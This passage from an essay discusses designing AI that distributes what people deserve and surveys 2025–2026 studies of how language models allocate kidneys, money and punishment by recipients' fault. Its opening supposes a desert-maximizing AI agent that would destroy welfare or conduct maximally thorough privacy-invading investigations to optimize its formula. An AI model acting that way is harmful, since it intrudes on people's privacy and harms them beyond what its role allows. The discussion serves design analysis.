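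To stop the agent from destroying welfare, designers can drop the penalty for having more than one deserves, as one of Arrhenius's alternative principles allows. The quadratic example function would then equal w whenever w is at least d. More welfare would always be an improvement, and the agent would not need to investigate anyone when there was plenty for all. But it would not object to Berit's living in luxury on her victims' savings, once the victims had what they deserved from another source. Designers who want to keep the penalty can instead rule out negative desert levels. Considering each person alone, the agent would then never gain by pushing anyone below 10, though it would still take welfare from the lottery winner. Retributivists would reject both changes.

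Investigation is harder to limit with a penalty. Suppose the designers subtract 2 units for each person whose privacy the agent invades. The agent will no longer consult the witness who is right 80 per cent of the time, because doing so is worth only 1.8 units. But certainty is worth 5 units, so the agent will conduct the most thorough investigation it can. The penalty would have to increase with the depth of the intrusion.

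A simpler option is to restrict which facts the AI may consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which a government gives people what they deserve only on grounds relevant to its role. It would pay tax refunds and provide police protection to those who deserve them, but would not track anyone's virtue or happiness. An AI could have a similarly limited role and use only the records that role requires. Much of what people deserve would then no longer affect what they get. A hospital's AI that could consider only medical facts would have no reason to give the drug to Ana rather than Berit.

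## How current AI systems treat more and less deserving people

People already ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice about who should get help. Researchers have begun to measure whether a recipient's past affects the answer, though nobody has given today's AI systems a desert formula to maximise.

Suppose a model gives the only available kidney to a non-drinker rather than a former heavy drinker. It may treat the drinking itself as weakening the drinker's claim, as a theory of desert could. It may use the drinking to predict the risk of a relapse, which could ruin the new kidney. Or it may reproduce what people usually say about such cases, because models learn from human writing and ratings. An experimenter can separate desert from prediction by stating in the prompt that the drinking has no bearing on the future. Imitation is harder to rule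 out, because any of the three explanations could account for a model whose choices match most people's.

Few experiments include such a statement. The closest thing to a direct test of desert appeared in August 2026.

### One kidney and two patients

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They ran seven of these both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for a total of 19 configurations. The model can choose between two patients or decide randomly. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour. Patient B drank heavily, took drugs or smoked, but stopped after the diagnosis. B's doctor thinks a relapse is unlikely and expects B to recover as well and live as long as A.

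In an earlier study of the same scenarios, 67.6 per cent of people chose A, 3.2 per cent chose B, and the rest decided randomly. The models decided randomly in 82.6 per cent of 1,710 trials.

The models' other answers suggest that they did this even though they saw something to blame in B's conduct. The table shows average agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages for people combine three versions of the story, which differed in what B knew about the risk. People's answers changed little between versions.

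| Statement | People | Models, if B knew the risk | Models, if B could not easily have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding by B's behaviour would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| It is B's own fault if A gets the kidney | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |

When B knew the risk, the models held B about as responsible for the kidney failure as people did, yet they gave A the kidney in only 24.2 per cent of trials. They did so in 7.5 per cent of trials when B could not easily have known. The results were similar whether B lacked the information or had been falsely reassured, and whether the reassurance came from a person or an AI. The models' judgments therefore fit the principle that people can become less deserving only through something they are responsible for, although the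 models rarely acted on those judgments.

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* points out that responsibility also requires control over the behaviour, which addiction may undermine. A model could therefore give weight to desert and still ignore heavy drinking. But the models rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at 6.38 out of 7 when B knew the risk, so doubts about control probably explain little of the result.

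The models still preferred chance when the wording changed. In a follow-up with five models, they took the third option in 79.3 per cent of trials when it read "decide randomly" and 73.5 per cent when it read "flip a coin". The question format had a larger effect. In the main experiment, each model answered many similar scenarios in one conversation. When the researchers asked each question separately, random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent, and choices of A and of B both rose. The headline figure therefore probably overstates how often a model would randomise if asked only once.

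Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4 mini were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never randomised, while GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern but chose B in about a fifth of trials. The order of the patients could have affected these choices, because the blameless patient was always Patient A. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026), a separate audit of GPT-5, found that the model selected whichever patient came first in 76.6 per cent of comparisons. A similar bias here would make models look more responsive to B's fault than they are, so it can't explain why they chose A less often than people did.

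Hosseini and colleagues think the models are following a principle of equal treatment. They collected reasoning or explanations from five configurations over 450 trials. In 279 of these, the model rated B highly responsible and still randomised, and 97 per cent of those explanations both acknowledged the responsibility and appealed to fairness. This is limited evidence, because the explanations were sorted by keyword search and the reason a model gives may not be what produced its choice. The models' choices could also come from developers training them to avoid answers that seem discriminatory. The researchers doubt that this training explains everything, because the models actively call it unfair to decide by behaviour, but the same training could have taught them to say that.

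The study also tested a case in which a patient's past conduct affects the outcome of treatment. In a scenario about hip replacement, smoking hasn't caused the patient's condition but raises the risk of infection after surgery. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85 per cent of trials, whereas it randomised in every trial about smokers who needed a kidney or lung cancer treatment. It behaved like a system that treats smoking as a predictor of outcomes but not as a fault. DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning chose the non-smoker in 33 per cent of kidney trials and 73 per cent of hip replacement trials. Most other models changed little between scenarios, and the difference across all configurations was not statistically significant.

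Even the kidney experiment tests only part of what desert theorists mean by desert. B's drinking harmed B, and neither patient has done anything notably good or bad to anyone else. A model that ignores drinking might still favour Ana, who nursed the dying, over Berit, who cheated pensioners. Giving the patients the same prognosis also doesn't remove every practical reason to choose A. Some people may have chosen A because a policy of putting drinkers second might discourage drinking.

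### Money for people who caused their own need

Language models respond much more strongly to fault when they divide money. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among applicants based on their written appeals for help with rent, medical costs or education. Each model answered 840 prompts. Some varied the cause of the need, and others varied the applicants' race or gender, signalled by their names. In one rent scenario, the applicant lost a job after months of weak sales, quit in the hope of finding better work, or was fired for missing shifts because of drinking. In another version, the applicant who was fired for drinking has started treatment and has been sober for over 30 days.

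On average, applicants whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose need came from a voluntary choice, who in turn received $691 more than those whose need had a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Among applicants with a stigmatised cause, those taking corrective action, such as treatment, received $795 more than those who were not. The typical model split the money equally every time when otherwise identical appeals differed only in the race or gender the names suggested, but in 3 per cent of prompts when they differed only in the cause of the need.

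Lukk concludes that the models reproduce human judgments of who deserves help. But the benchmark compares the models with patterns from surveys about welfare, and no human participants divided money among these applicants.

The responses to the appeals may also reflect predictions about how much good the money will do. An applicant who is in treatment may be more likely to keep a job and pay next month's rent, so the same money might do more lasting good. This could account for much of the $795. It explains the gap between losing a job and quitting one less well, though a model might predict that someone who quits will need help again. In the rent cases, adding that every applicant has a secure job starting next month would remove much of this difference in prospects.

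Both the money and kidney studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Haiku clearly favoured less blameworthy applicants for money, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain why the results differ. The tasks also differed. Money is divisible, going without a few hundred dollars is rarely fatal, medicine has its own norms against judging patients, and the kidney experiment gave the patients equal prospects. Any of these differences might explain why the models took fault into account for money but set it aside for kidneys.

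### Drinking and crime without equal prospects

Most earlier studies of organ allocation by language models don't separate fault from prognosis. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (*Who Gets the Kidney?*, 2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, 14 choices between patients who differed in age, number of dependents and how much they drank before diagnosis. Each model answered the set 60 times. When only drinking differed, the models generally favoured the lighter drinker, as most people did.

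A second experiment, with 289 people and 30 runs of each model, used 28 comparisons that varied patients' age, drinking and general health. People usually gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B chose the rare drinker over the frequent drinker whatever their ages or health. In a third experiment, with 150 people and 30 responses per model to each question, some patients had committed serious crimes. In the models' choices, differences in drinking or dependent children often did not outweigh a difference in crimes, even when they did in people's choices.

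Someone who has five drinks a day may be more likely to damage a new kidney, so a model could favour the lighter drinker for reasons other than desert. Crime has less to do with medical success, but a model's choice might reflect a prediction that a past offender will harm others again. Dickerson and colleagues also found that models rarely chose to flip a coin, whereas models in the 2026 experiment usually chose to randomise. Equal prospects may explain the difference, although only Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies.

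People's own choices also mix judgments about desert with predictions about outcomes. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), ten participants thought a patient's obesity mattered because it might affect the surgery or its results, and two thought it mattered if the patient was responsible for it. Some held a patient's serious violent crimes against them, while others refused to because they thought crimes weren't medically relevant or because of bias in the wider system. A model that matched people's choices perfectly would therefore reproduce this mixture.

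It is also easy to produce such a match by imitation. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people. One of them, Qwen 3 14B, went from predicting 58 per cent of the same people's other choices to predicting 77 per cent. Before training, the models had chosen the lighter drinker less often than people did, and afterwards they did so about as often. But a simple decision tree, a program that asks a short series of questions about the two patients, reached 78 per cent, and nobody would say that it has a view about what drinkers deserve. (Freedman and colleagues had already used public judgments to set the weights in a kidney-exchange algorithm in 2020.)

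Tests of moral knowledge have the same limitation. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) explains that the ETHICS dataset includes claims of the form "I deserve X because of Y", which impartial observers have labelled reasonable or unreasonable. A high score shows that a model can tell which claims people accept, but not that it would give anyone more or less because of those claims.

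### Punishment in games

In economic games, researchers can observe how a model responds to what another player has just done. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) compared five models with people in a 60-round game. In each round, one player divides $30 with another. A third player, who has $10 and no stake in the division, can accept it or pay to wipe out the first player's earnings. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were among the models that often paid to punish, though their behaviour varied considerably. *Outraged AI* (2025) also used a 60-round game of this kind and asked the punishers about their emotions. It concludes that the models prioritised emotion over cost when enforcing fairness.

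Each round in the first study has new players, so the punisher can't gain by changing anyone's later behavior. But a dislike of inequality could produce the same choices as a concern for desert. If the first player keeps $25 and gives away $5, punishment leaves them with $0 and the other player with $5, which shrinks the gap from $20 to $5. A version in which a random draw sets the division would help separate the two explanations, since a model that was punishing because of the first player's choice should then punish less.

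Games with repeated rounds are harder to interpret. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common pool and can then pay to punish one another. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes a prompt instructing the model to decide whether punishment is "a worthwhile strategy to enforce cooperation". A model that follows this instruction punishes to increase cooperation in later rounds, regardless of how it would answer questions about desert.

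Some models even punish the wrong players. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players who contributed more tended to receive more punishment. Only the model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) aimed its punishment at low contributors. People who punish generous players may be retaliating for earlier punishment, but the models showed almost no sign of retaliation. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered the models'.

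### Separating merit from luck and usefulness

An experiment that economists have run on people would also suit language models well. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), two workers compete for a prize, which is awarded either by performance or by chance. An MBA student then chooses how much of the winner's earnings to transfer to the loser. The earnings are the same in both cases, so someone who only dislikes inequality will transfer the same amount, while someone who cares about merit will transfer less when performance decided the winner.

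The winner's performance might still predict future work, and rewarding it might encourage more. An experimenter could rule out both possibilities by adapting the case of Ines, who saved her workplace from a flood, and Jonas, who did not. The experimenter would state in the prompt that both are about to retire, that a bonus would do each of them equal good, and that nobody will learn why either received it. In half the prompts, Jonas would be the one who stopped the flood, to cancel out any effect of names or order. If a model favoured whoever stopped the flood only when these statements were left out, it was probably using the deed as a guide to future benefits.

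If the preference remained, the model might still have learned it from human writing. That wouldn't make it any less a response to what the person did, since people also learn much of what they think about desert from others. Testing the model on unfamiliar cases would help show whether it had learned a general rule or only the usual verdicts on drinkers and thieves.

Tests of how models treat good deeds need particular care, because a good deed can also be a sign of privilege. Gandhi and Balas made GPT-5 choose between two patients 30,618 times, after telling it that both had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. A major donor had about a 32 per cent chance of being selected over an otherwise similar patient who had never donated. The model was more likely reacting to signs of privilege than penalising generosity, since prestigious jobs and friendships with the institution's leaders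 lowered a patient's chances by similar amounts. A better test would use a good deed that brings no status or influence, such as a poor patient's anonymous gift.
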